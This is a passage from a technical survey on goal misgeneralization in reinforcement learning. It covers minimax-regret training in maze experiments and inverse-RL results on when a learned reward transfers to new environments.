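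The deployment mix is one of the mixes the adversary could have chosen, so the policy's regret on it is no higher than its worst-case regret. The lowest possible worst-case regret is 0, because a policy that observes the level can act optimally on each one. The proof does not depend on which proxy goals exist, so designers do not have to know them. If the adversary misses the worst case by η, the bound rises from ε to ε + η. Conversely, a policy whose expected return is within ε of the best on every mix of levels must be within ε of minimax regret.

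Minimax training replaces the average training regret in the no-refitting condition with the highest regret on any level. The condition then holds automatically, with ν = 1 and a remainder of 0.

### How much training regret is low enough?

Ordinary training can also satisfy the condition, with a constant that depends on α and β. Abdel Sadek and colleagues do not derive this link, but it follows from their definitions under one added assumption. Suppose that deployment changes only the share of distinguishing levels, so that distinguishing levels are distributed alike in training and deployment, and so are the others. Let G_D be a policy's average regret on distinguishing levels and G_N its average regret on the rest. Then

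training regret = α·G_D + (1 − α)·G_N

deployment regret = β·G_D + (1 − β)·G_N

Multiplying the training regret by β/α gives β·G_D + (β/α)·(1 − α)·G_N. The first term is the same as in the deployment regret, and the second is at least (1 − β)·G_N because β is larger than α. Therefore, for every policy,

deployment regret ≤ (β/α) · training regret

This is the condition without refitting, with ν = α/β and ε = 0. If 1% of training levels and 90% of deployment levels are distinguishing, the factor 1/ν is 90. A training regret of 0.001 then allows a deployment regret of up to 0.09, and a training regret of 0.01 allows up to 0.9, so the bound rules out almost nothing. No smaller factor works in general, because a policy with a regret of 1 on every distinguishing level and 0 elsewhere reaches the bound exactly. If α is 0, there is no finite factor.

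To guarantee a deployment regret of at most 0.05, the training regret would have to be below about 0.00056. Checking this takes many levels, because a sample of 100 random training levels has a 37% chance of containing no distinguishing level, in which case an agent that pursues the proxy would look perfect.

The added assumption is strong. Without it, the factor is the largest ratio of any level's probability in deployment to its probability in training. If the coin is only slightly away from the end of the level in the distinguishing training levels but can be anywhere in deployment, some deployment levels never occur in training and the ratio is infinite.

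### Experiments with mice in mazes

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested both kinds of training in three environments, each with a mouse in a maze of 13 by 13 cells. They varied the share of distinguishing levels in training from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison, and tested the trained agents on mostly distinguishing levels. Ordinary training used domain randomization, which draws levels at random from the training distribution. It stopped failing only when the share was high enough:

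| Environment | Intended goal | Proxy goal | Share of distinguishing levels needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top left-hand corner | About 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | About 1% |
| Keys and Chests | Open chests | Collect keys as well as open chests | About 10% |

Below these shares, the agents still did well on ordinary levels but pursued the proxy goal on levels that distinguished it from the intended one. The share needed for Cheese in the Corner is well above the 2% used in CoinRun, where moving the coin in that share of levels sharply reduced how often agents missed it.

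The researchers used two methods for minimax training. Prioritized level replay samples levels from the training distribution and keeps those with the highest estimated regret in a store of 4,096 levels for further training. ACCEL does the same but also makes small random changes to stored levels. In the main experiments, these changes could add a wall or move the mouse's starting point, but could not turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one.

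Both methods need an estimate of regret, which requires an estimate of the best possible return on each level. The researchers tried a practical estimate, the highest return the agent had achieved on the level, and the exact value, which they computed by solving each maze.

In Cheese in the Corner, all the regret-based methods learned to go for the cheese when 1% of levels were distinguishing, and some did so at lower shares. ACCEL with exact regret was the most reliable, remaining robust in all three environments at every share above 0, down to 1 level in 100,000. At that share, random sampling over the 200 million training steps used in the cheese environments would draw about 1.6 million levels, and only about 16 of them would be distinguishing.

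The practical estimate was less reliable. In Keys and Chests, ACCEL with this estimate did worse than random sampling. The distinguishing levels had ten keys and only three chests, so the agent rarely achieved a high return by chance. The method therefore underestimated the return possible on those levels and did not favour them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that ACCEL's greater flexibility made the problem worse by letting biased estimates distort the choice of levels further.

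Each regret-based method except ACCEL with exact regret also had a share below which it failed. In tests on 122 mazes with the same walls but different cheese positions, some agents that mostly succeeded still missed the cheese in certain places.

Several further experiments bear on why the methods worked:

- When ACCEL's random changes could move the cheese, it prevented goal misgeneralization even if no distinguishing level occurred in the original training distribution. Its supply of levels mattered more than the share in the original data.
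- Longer training helped a little. In Cheese on a Dish with 0.1% distinguishing levels, random sampling gradually stopped failing after 200 million steps. At lower shares, even 1.5 billion steps did not make it as robust as most regret-based methods were after 200 million.
- An adversary that looked for low return instead of high regret was useless. In Cheese in the Corner, it filled about 80% of its store with mazes in which the mouse could not reach the cheese. Every policy has a return of 0 on such a level, so the agent learned nothing from it. Its regret is also 0, so a regret-based adversary soon discards it.
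- In another version of Cheese in the Corner, the distinguishing levels in training had the cheese only in a region near the corner, while the test put it anywhere. Random sampling failed for every size of region. The regret-based methods sometimes succeeded, although the ratio of probabilities above gives no finite bound in this case.

The network's inputs also affected robustness. In Cheese on a Dish, the agent received the dish's position in six identical channels and the cheese's position in one. With one channel for each, all methods were fairly robust even when distinguishing levels were rare. The extra dish channels made random sampling much more likely to fail but had little effect on the regret-based methods. This resembles the earlier example, in which gradient descent favoured the larger of two features. A condition that must hold for every policy does not account for such biases,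 so it can be much stronger than a particular algorithm needs.

These environments are small, and the researchers knew the proxy goal in each and built the distinguishing levels themselves. The experiments show that regret-based training can find and use rare levels of this kind, but they provide little evidence about much larger environments with proxies that nobody has thought of.

### Must the possible levels include deployment?

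The minimax guarantee covers every mix of the levels available to the adversary, but no other levels. If the adversary's mazes all have the cheese in the corner, an agent that runs to the corner has a worst-case regret of 0. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that developers can train on distinguishing levels once they have identified them, for instance in a simulator. Where this is impossible, they point to other approaches, such as having the agent ask an expert for help in unfamiliar situations.

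The sorting arm needs an even larger set of levels, one that includes pairs of a task and a layout, because its new tasks change the rule as well as the parts. *Beyond Fixed Tasks* (2025) extends this kind of training from levels with one fixed task to such pairs. For the arm, however, somebody would have to supply a reward for every possible sorting rule, and the arm would have to observe which rule applied. These are again the requirements of zero-shot reinforcement learning and task descriptions.

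### Rewards on rare levels

The guarantee also assumes that the reward is correct on distinguishing levels, but Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that reward functions may be wrong in these unusual cases.

Regret-based training could make the damage worse. Suppose the arm should put heavy parts on the right, but the scale that determines its reward reads 1 in 1,000 light parts as heavy because they are shiny. An arm that sorts by true weight loses at most 0.001 in average return, so ordinary training puts little pressure on it to change. But a regret-maximizing adversary would keep selecting shiny light parts, because they are the levels with the highest regret, until the arm learned to put them on the right. The arm would then meet the guarantee for the reward as written but fail at the task the firm intended.

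### Finding the levels with high regret

Training requires a working method for finding the worst level, even though a theorem can assume an adversary that finds it. The exact estimates in the maze experiments came from a graph algorithm that solved each maze. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) notes that exact regret is intractable in complex environments because it requires the optimal policy, so practical methods use substitutes.

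*Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026) reports that current regret approximations fail to identify challenging levels, and that the problem grows with the size of the environment. It proposes a better approximation and a way of generating levels that gives the generator more frequent feedback. Together, these consistently outperform existing methods. However, the aim is general performance on new levels, so the results do not show how well the method exposes proxy goals.

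Some developers select levels by learnability instead of regret. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* uses this score, which favours levels that the agent sometimes solves but has not mastered. It could miss the levels that matter most here, because an agent that always runs to the corner never gets cheese placed elsewhere. Levels with the cheese elsewhere would therefore score low on learnability despite their high regret. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that nobody had studied how learnability-based training relates to goal misgeneralization.

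### Levels that look the same

Finally, the proof that the lowest worst-case regret is 0 relies on a policy that observes the level completely. Suppose instead that an arm earns 1 for choosing the correct bin but cannot tell whether that is the right or the left one. Its regret averages at least 0.5 over the two cases, as in the construction of Ye and colleagues, so choosing at random minimizes its worst-case regret. If only the right bin is ever correct in deployment, always choosing it would have a regret of 0, but the minimax policy still has a regret of 0.5.

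Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a version of their theorem for such cases that adds a term to the bound. The policy's expected return in deployment is at most ε + g below the best achievable, where g is the lowest worst-case regret any available policy can achieve minus the lowest regret any available policy can achieve on the deployment mix. In the example, g = 0.5 − 0 = 0.5.

The extra term can also weaken the guarantee on levels that the agent sees clearly. Once a pair of indistinguishable levels forces the worst-case regret to 0.5, the minimax objective gives the agent no reason to reduce its regret on any other level below 0.5. A policy that often ignores a clearly visible coin could still be a minimax policy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest a lexicographic refinement, in which training first minimizes the worst-case regret and then reduces regret on the remaining levels. This would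 restore the incentive to collect the visible coin, but the arm would still lack the information it needs to choose the correct bin.

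## When the agent is assumed to optimize one fixed reward

The condition without refitting has to hold for every policy the agent might learn, including policies that pursue one goal in the training environments and an unrelated goal everywhere else. We can exclude such policies by assuming that the agent acts optimally, or nearly so, for a single reward function that is the same in every environment. The agent's training behaviour then limits which reward function this can be, and the reward function determines what the agent does elsewhere.

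An agent assumed to optimize one fixed reward is also assumed to be near-optimal for that reward in new environments, so it can fail only by having the wrong reward. Most theorems on this come from inverse reinforcement learning, where an observer tries to infer an agent's reward by watching it act. The agent is usually called the expert.

### Rewards that call for the same behaviour

Some changes to a reward function never affect optimal behaviour. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number only changes the units. Adding a constant to the reward at every step of an endless task gives the agent the same bonus whatever it does.

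Potential-based shaping is a less obvious change. It assigns each state s a number Φ(s), the potential, and changes the reward for a step from s to s′ to

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

In the discounted sum over an episode, the potential of each state appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so every potential cancels except the starting state's. The agent cannot influence where it starts, so the best policy stays the same. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that this holds in every environment.

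Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, catalogue further changes that behaviour cannot reveal:

- If an action can lead to several states, only the average reward over those states matters. A designer can raise the reward for one outcome and lower it for another.
- An agent that always takes a best action shows which actions are best, but not by how much. The rewards for the other actions can vary widely as long as those actions remain worse.
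- Rewards in states that the agent can never reach have no effect on what it does.

Skalse and colleagues prove that if a reward may depend on the state in which a step ends, many rewards fit the training behaviour equally well, and that in a new environment these rewards can have any expected value for every action whose effects have changed. This is a serious problem for transfer, and the positive results below avoid it by assuming that the reward depends only on the current state, or on the current state and action.

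### A reward for an action or for a place

Even with that restriction, one environment is not enough to identify the reward. Suppose the sorting arm can swing left (action a) or right (action b) between two trays, x and y. In its original mounting, a always leads to x and b always leads to y. The arm should then swing left at every step, whether it receives a reward of 1 for taking action a or for being at x.

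The two rewards differ only by shaping and scale. With a discount factor of 0.9, let tray x have a potential of −1/0.9 and tray y a potential of 0. Shaping then turns a reward of 1 for action a into a reward of about 1.11 for every step that starts at x, and multiplying by 0.9 gives a reward of 1 for being at x.

Suppose the firm mounts the arm in reverse, so that a leads to y and b leads to x. An arm that optimizes a reward of 1 for taking action a keeps swinging left and stays at y, while an arm that optimizes a reward of 1 for being at x swings right. If the firm wants the arm at x and it starts at y, the best possible return is 0.9 + 0.9² + … = 9. The first arm gets 0, so its regret is 9.

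This is consistent with the shaping theorem. In the term γ·Φ(s′), s′ is the tray where the arm lands. Shaping therefore turns the first reward into the second only while left swings land at x, and the two rewards stop being equivalent once the firm turns the arm round.

### Environments designed to reveal a reward

In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) let the observer design environments with any transition probabilities. They assume that the reward depends only on the state and that the agent is exactly optimal. The observer proceeds in two stages.

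In the first stage, the observer pairs up the states and lets the agent either stay where it is or move to the partner state. The agent's choice shows which of the two has the higher reward. The observer repeats this with the winners, as in a knockout tournament, to find the state with the highest reward, and runs a similar tournament to find the lowest. In the second stage, the observer has the agent choose, in each remaining state, between staying for good and taking a gamble that leads permanently to the worst state with probability α and to the best state otherwise. The α at which the agent switches determines the state's reward on a scale from 0 to 1. The observer can search for this value in all states at once by halving the range each time.

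The number of environments needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of states. For 100 states and a precision of 0.01, about 21 environments are enough, with seven for each of the two tournaments and seven for the gambles. The result is exact up to scale and an added constant, except that no experiment can rule out a constant reward. An agent whose reward is the same everywhere is indifferent between all actions, so it could produce any behaviour.

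Real designers can rarely choose transition probabilities freely. Amin and Singh also tested an observer who could only add or remove walls in a 10-by-10 maze with rewards of up to 10. With a single maze, the best of 1,300 combinations of maze and settings still misjudged the reward of at least one state by more than 5. Choosing further mazes to rule out as many candidate rewards as possible was an effective way to recover the rewards.

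### When are two environments enough?

An agent reveals more about its reward if it sometimes takes inferior actions in a predictable way. An entropy-regularized agent maximizes its reward plus a constant τ times the entropy of its action probabilities, which measures how random its choices are. It takes every action some of the time and better actions exponentially more often, so we can infer how much better one action is than another from how often the agent takes each.

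*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) shows which reward functions make one such policy optimal. For any choice of state values, exactly one reward function produces those values and makes the policy optimal. With 100 states and four actions, the reward has 400 entries and the policy has 300 independent numbers, so the reward still has 100 degrees of freedom once the policy is known.

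A second environment with the same reward can remove this ambiguity. According to *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the reward stays ambiguous if non-trivial shaping potentials in the two environments change it in the same way. Otherwise, Cao and colleagues prove that at most one reward fits both policies, up to an added constant.

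*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) turns this into a test a designer can compute. Let T_a be the matrix of transition probabilities for action a, I the identity matrix and γ the discount factor. For each of the two environments, the designer stacks the matrices I − γ·T_a for all actions into a column of blocks, then puts the two columns side by side. With S states, the reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when the combined matrix has rank 2S − 1. The arm's two mountings pass this test, with a rank of 3 for two trays. So did all 100 pairs of random environments tested in the paper. Two agents with different discount factors in the same environment can also be enough to identify the reward up to a constant.

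No number of environments is enough to identify the reward if the state includes an exogenous variable, meaning one the agent's actions don't affect. Suppose the brightness of the workshop varies over the day. A bonus for bright hours would not change the arm's behaviour in any such workshop, so observers could not tell whether its reward included one. The bonus would affect behaviour only in a workshop where the arm could reach the light switch.

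Predicting behaviour in one particular new environment can require less than identifying the reward. Rolland and colleagues consider all the rewards consistent with expert behaviour in two training environments. They prove that these rewards all lead to optimal behaviour in a third environment if and only if observing an expert there would rule none of them out. In a gridworld with wind as an exogenous variable, they recovered a reward from four experts facing different mixes of wind. It produced optimal behaviour under other mixes, even though they never identified the true reward.

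### How different must the environments be?

The rank condition assumes that the observer knows each expert's policy exactly. In *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024) give an example where the condition holds but is not enough without that knowledge. Actions have no effect in one expert's environment and only a slight effect in the other's, so both experts are nearly optimal even for the exact opposite of their true reward. An agent that optimizes this opposite reward does badly in a third environment, where actions matter.

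Under each of the two transition laws, the reward changes that leave behaviour the same form a subspace. Both subspaces contain the constants, so the first principal angle between them is always 0. The second principal angle, θ, shows how close they come to sharing another direction, so it serves as a measure of how different the two laws are.

These angles are easy to compute for the two trays. The table compares an entropy-regularized arm that optimizes "a pays 0.9" with one that optimizes "being at x pays 1", with τ = 1. The payment of 0.9 makes the two arms behave identically in the original mounting.

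| Environment | Left swings if a pays 0.9 | Left swings if x pays 1 | Angle θ to the original mounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original mounting | 71.1% | 71.1% | 0° |
| Original, but 1% of swings end at the wrong tray | 71.1% | 70.7% | 0.57° |
| Turned round | 71.1% | 28.9% | 84° |

The second and third environments each satisfy the rank condition when paired with the original mounting. But an observer would need tens of thousands of swings to notice the difference in the second, and a few dozen in the third.

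Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that if two experts are each within ε̂ of optimal under the inferred reward, then an agent that optimizes this reward has, under the true one and in any environment with the same states and actions, a regret of at most

ε̂ / ( η·σ·sin²(θ/2) )

The constants η and σ depend on the regularization and the environments. If they stay the same, replacing the turned mounting with the slipping one makes the bound about 18,000 times weaker.

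The bound's constants are a greater obstacle. For the original and turned mountings, with rewards between −1 and 1 and a random starting tray, the explicit version of the bound multiplies ε̂ by about 3 × 10^18. With Tsallis entropy as the regularizer instead, the factor is still about 4 × 10^12. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour acknowledge that the factor tends to be large and point out that it describes the worst case. In their gridworld experiments, the recovered reward transferred better when the winds were stronger and therefore more distinct, as the theorem predicts.

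They also prove a guarantee for a single training environment. It covers only new environments close to the training one, as measured by the largest principal angle instead of the second.

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) studies how to pick training environments from a fixed list, assuming that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. After a first pass through the list, the method repeatedly picks the environment in which the expert's behaviour would be most informative. The error bound for a new environment has two parts. The first is inversely proportional to the number of demonstrations, up to logarithmic factors. The second comes from aspects of the reward that matter in the new environment but don't affect behaviour in any environment on the list, so more data from the list cannot reduce it.

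In one experiment, Villin and colleagues collected 100 demonstrations from ten environments that differed to varying degrees, then measured the worst regret over 1,000 unseen environments. The worst regret was 0.126 when the method actively chose environments from the start, 0.196 when it cycled through them, and 0.244 when all the demonstrations came from one environment. With demonstrations from one environment, copying the expert's policy gave a lower worst regret, 0.200, than inferring a reward.

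Their method often chose mazes in which the expert could not reach any goal. In an open maze of this kind, an entropy-regularized expert moves at random, which shows that it values none of the places it can reach. In the experiments with mice, the agents learned nothing from mazes with unreachable cheese. With an entropy bonus, they would learn from these mazes, because an agent that headed for the corner anyway would lose some of the bonus.

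### Varied surroundings and varied tasks

The rank condition resembles the requirement that training heads span the feature space, but it requires a different kind of variation. Heads that span the space come from many different tasks, which may all share one environment, and they give the agent features from which a refit can recover a new head. The rank condition instead requires one reward under different transition laws. This narrows down the reward itself, so the prediction for a new environment involves no refit.

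Neither condition implies the other. Two hundred sorting rules in one mounting could span every feature without determining, for any rule, whether the arm values a movement or the place where the movement ends. Two mountings with a single rule can satisfy the rank condition, although one head spans only one direction. Spanning r features takes at least r tasks, whereas two environments can be enough to satisfy the rank condition for any number of states.

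A robot arm with many sorting rules can have one fixed reward only if the current rule is part of the state. The rule is an exogenous variable because the arm cannot change it. If a rule never came up in training, the arm never reached the states that include it, and its training behaviour is no evidence of its reward in those states. Assuming a fixed reward can therefore help predict what an agent does in new surroundings, but not what it does under a new rule.

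CoinRun has a similar problem if each screen counts as a state, because moving the coin creates states that the agent never reached in training. A designer can avoid this by assuming that the reward is a weighted sum of a few features, such as one for the coin and one for the end of the level. Rolland and colleagues give a rank condition for rewards of this form. The designer still needs levels that separate the two features.

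### Does a trained network have one fixed reward?

A network might pursue different goals in different contexts. The CoinRun agent's actor and critic had learned different proxies, so it is unclear whether an observer would infer the actor's reward or the critic's. Rolland and colleagues also note that some tasks do not correspond to any reward function. For example, under ordinary reward maximization, no reward function corresponds to the arm's task of sending parts left and right with equal probability.

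In a single environment, assuming that an agent optimizes one fixed reward barely constrains its policy. Cao and colleagues showed that every policy that gives each action a nonzero probability is exactly optimal for some reward, including the policy of a badly broken robot.

The assumption that an agent optimizes one fixed reward can be tested across environments, which is the best reply to the objection. With 100 states and four actions, two policies contain 600 independent numbers, but a reward function has only 400 entries, so most pairs of policies fit no common reward. An observer could infer a reward from an agent's behaviour in some environments, use it to predict the agent's behaviour in others, and check the predictions. Some apparent changes of goal might turn out to fit one reward. The maze agent that went for nearby cheese but otherwise ran to the corner may have had a single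 reward for reaching either place, with discounting that favoured the closer one.

The experiments in this section do not settle the matter for trained networks, because the researchers constructed their experts to be optimal for one reward. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, as well as Villin and colleagues, do extend the bounds in their theorems to imperfect experts by adding a term for the expert's suboptimality. But this term measures deviations in the training environments, so it would not reflect a second goal that becomes active only in the new environment.

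### What near-optimal behaviour leaves open

Identification also becomes harder as agents become more decisive. An ordinary optimal arm in the original mounting swings left every time, whether the reward for doing so is 1 or 0.001. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour expect guarantees like theirs to be difficult to obtain without regularization unless the reward is restricted further. Even with regularization, halving τ from 1 to 0.5 in the example with two trays makes their bound about a billion times weaker.

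The observer must also know how the agent trades off rewards over time. According to *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024), if the observer assumes the wrong discount factors, the true reward may not be among those that reproduce the experts' behaviour. A network's effective discount factor may differ from the one its designers used in training.

Better environments can compensate for some of this. Amin and Singh use gambles to recover the relative size of rewards from an agent that always takes the best action, because the probabilities in the environment provide the scale. Restricting the reward to a few known features also helps by leaving less to identify. These remedies require the designer either to control the agent's surroundings closely or to know in advance what it might value.

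### From an observer's inference to a limit on training

A more basic objection is that these theorems describe what an observer can infer about the agent's reward. Training determines that reward, and identifying it afterwards does not make it the right one.

The mathematics can be turned round, however. The theorem of Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour rests on a lemma that holds for any two rewards in the permitted class. Let one be the intended reward and the other the reward that the agent actually optimizes. In training environment k, let d_k be the distance between them after removing differences that are due to shaping. The lemma then gives

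(σ/2)·d_k² ≤ the agent's regret under the intended reward ≤ d_k²/(2η)

Suppose the agent's regret is at most ε̂ in each of two training environments. Both distances are then at most √(2ε̂/σ), by the left-hand inequality. If the angle between the transition laws is θ, the two rewards can differ by at most √(2ε̂/σ)/sin(θ/2), apart from a constant. The right-hand inequality then limits the agent's regret in a new environment to ε̂/(η·σ·sin²(θ/2)), the same bound as before.

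When the agent is assumed to optimize one fixed reward, the condition involves no refitting, has to hold only for such agents, and has a remainder of 0. It constrains the objective because an agent with low regret in both environments cannot have a reward that leads to high regret elsewhere. However, the regret has to include the entropy bonus, and with a factor as large as 3 × 10^18, it would have to be far too small to measure.

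The constraint also depends on which environments the agent trained in. If the arm trains only in its original mounting, a reward of 0.9 for a and a reward of 1 for being at x both give a training regret of 0. An observer who later watches the arm in the turned mounting can tell within a few dozen swings which reward it has, but by then training has given the arm that reward.
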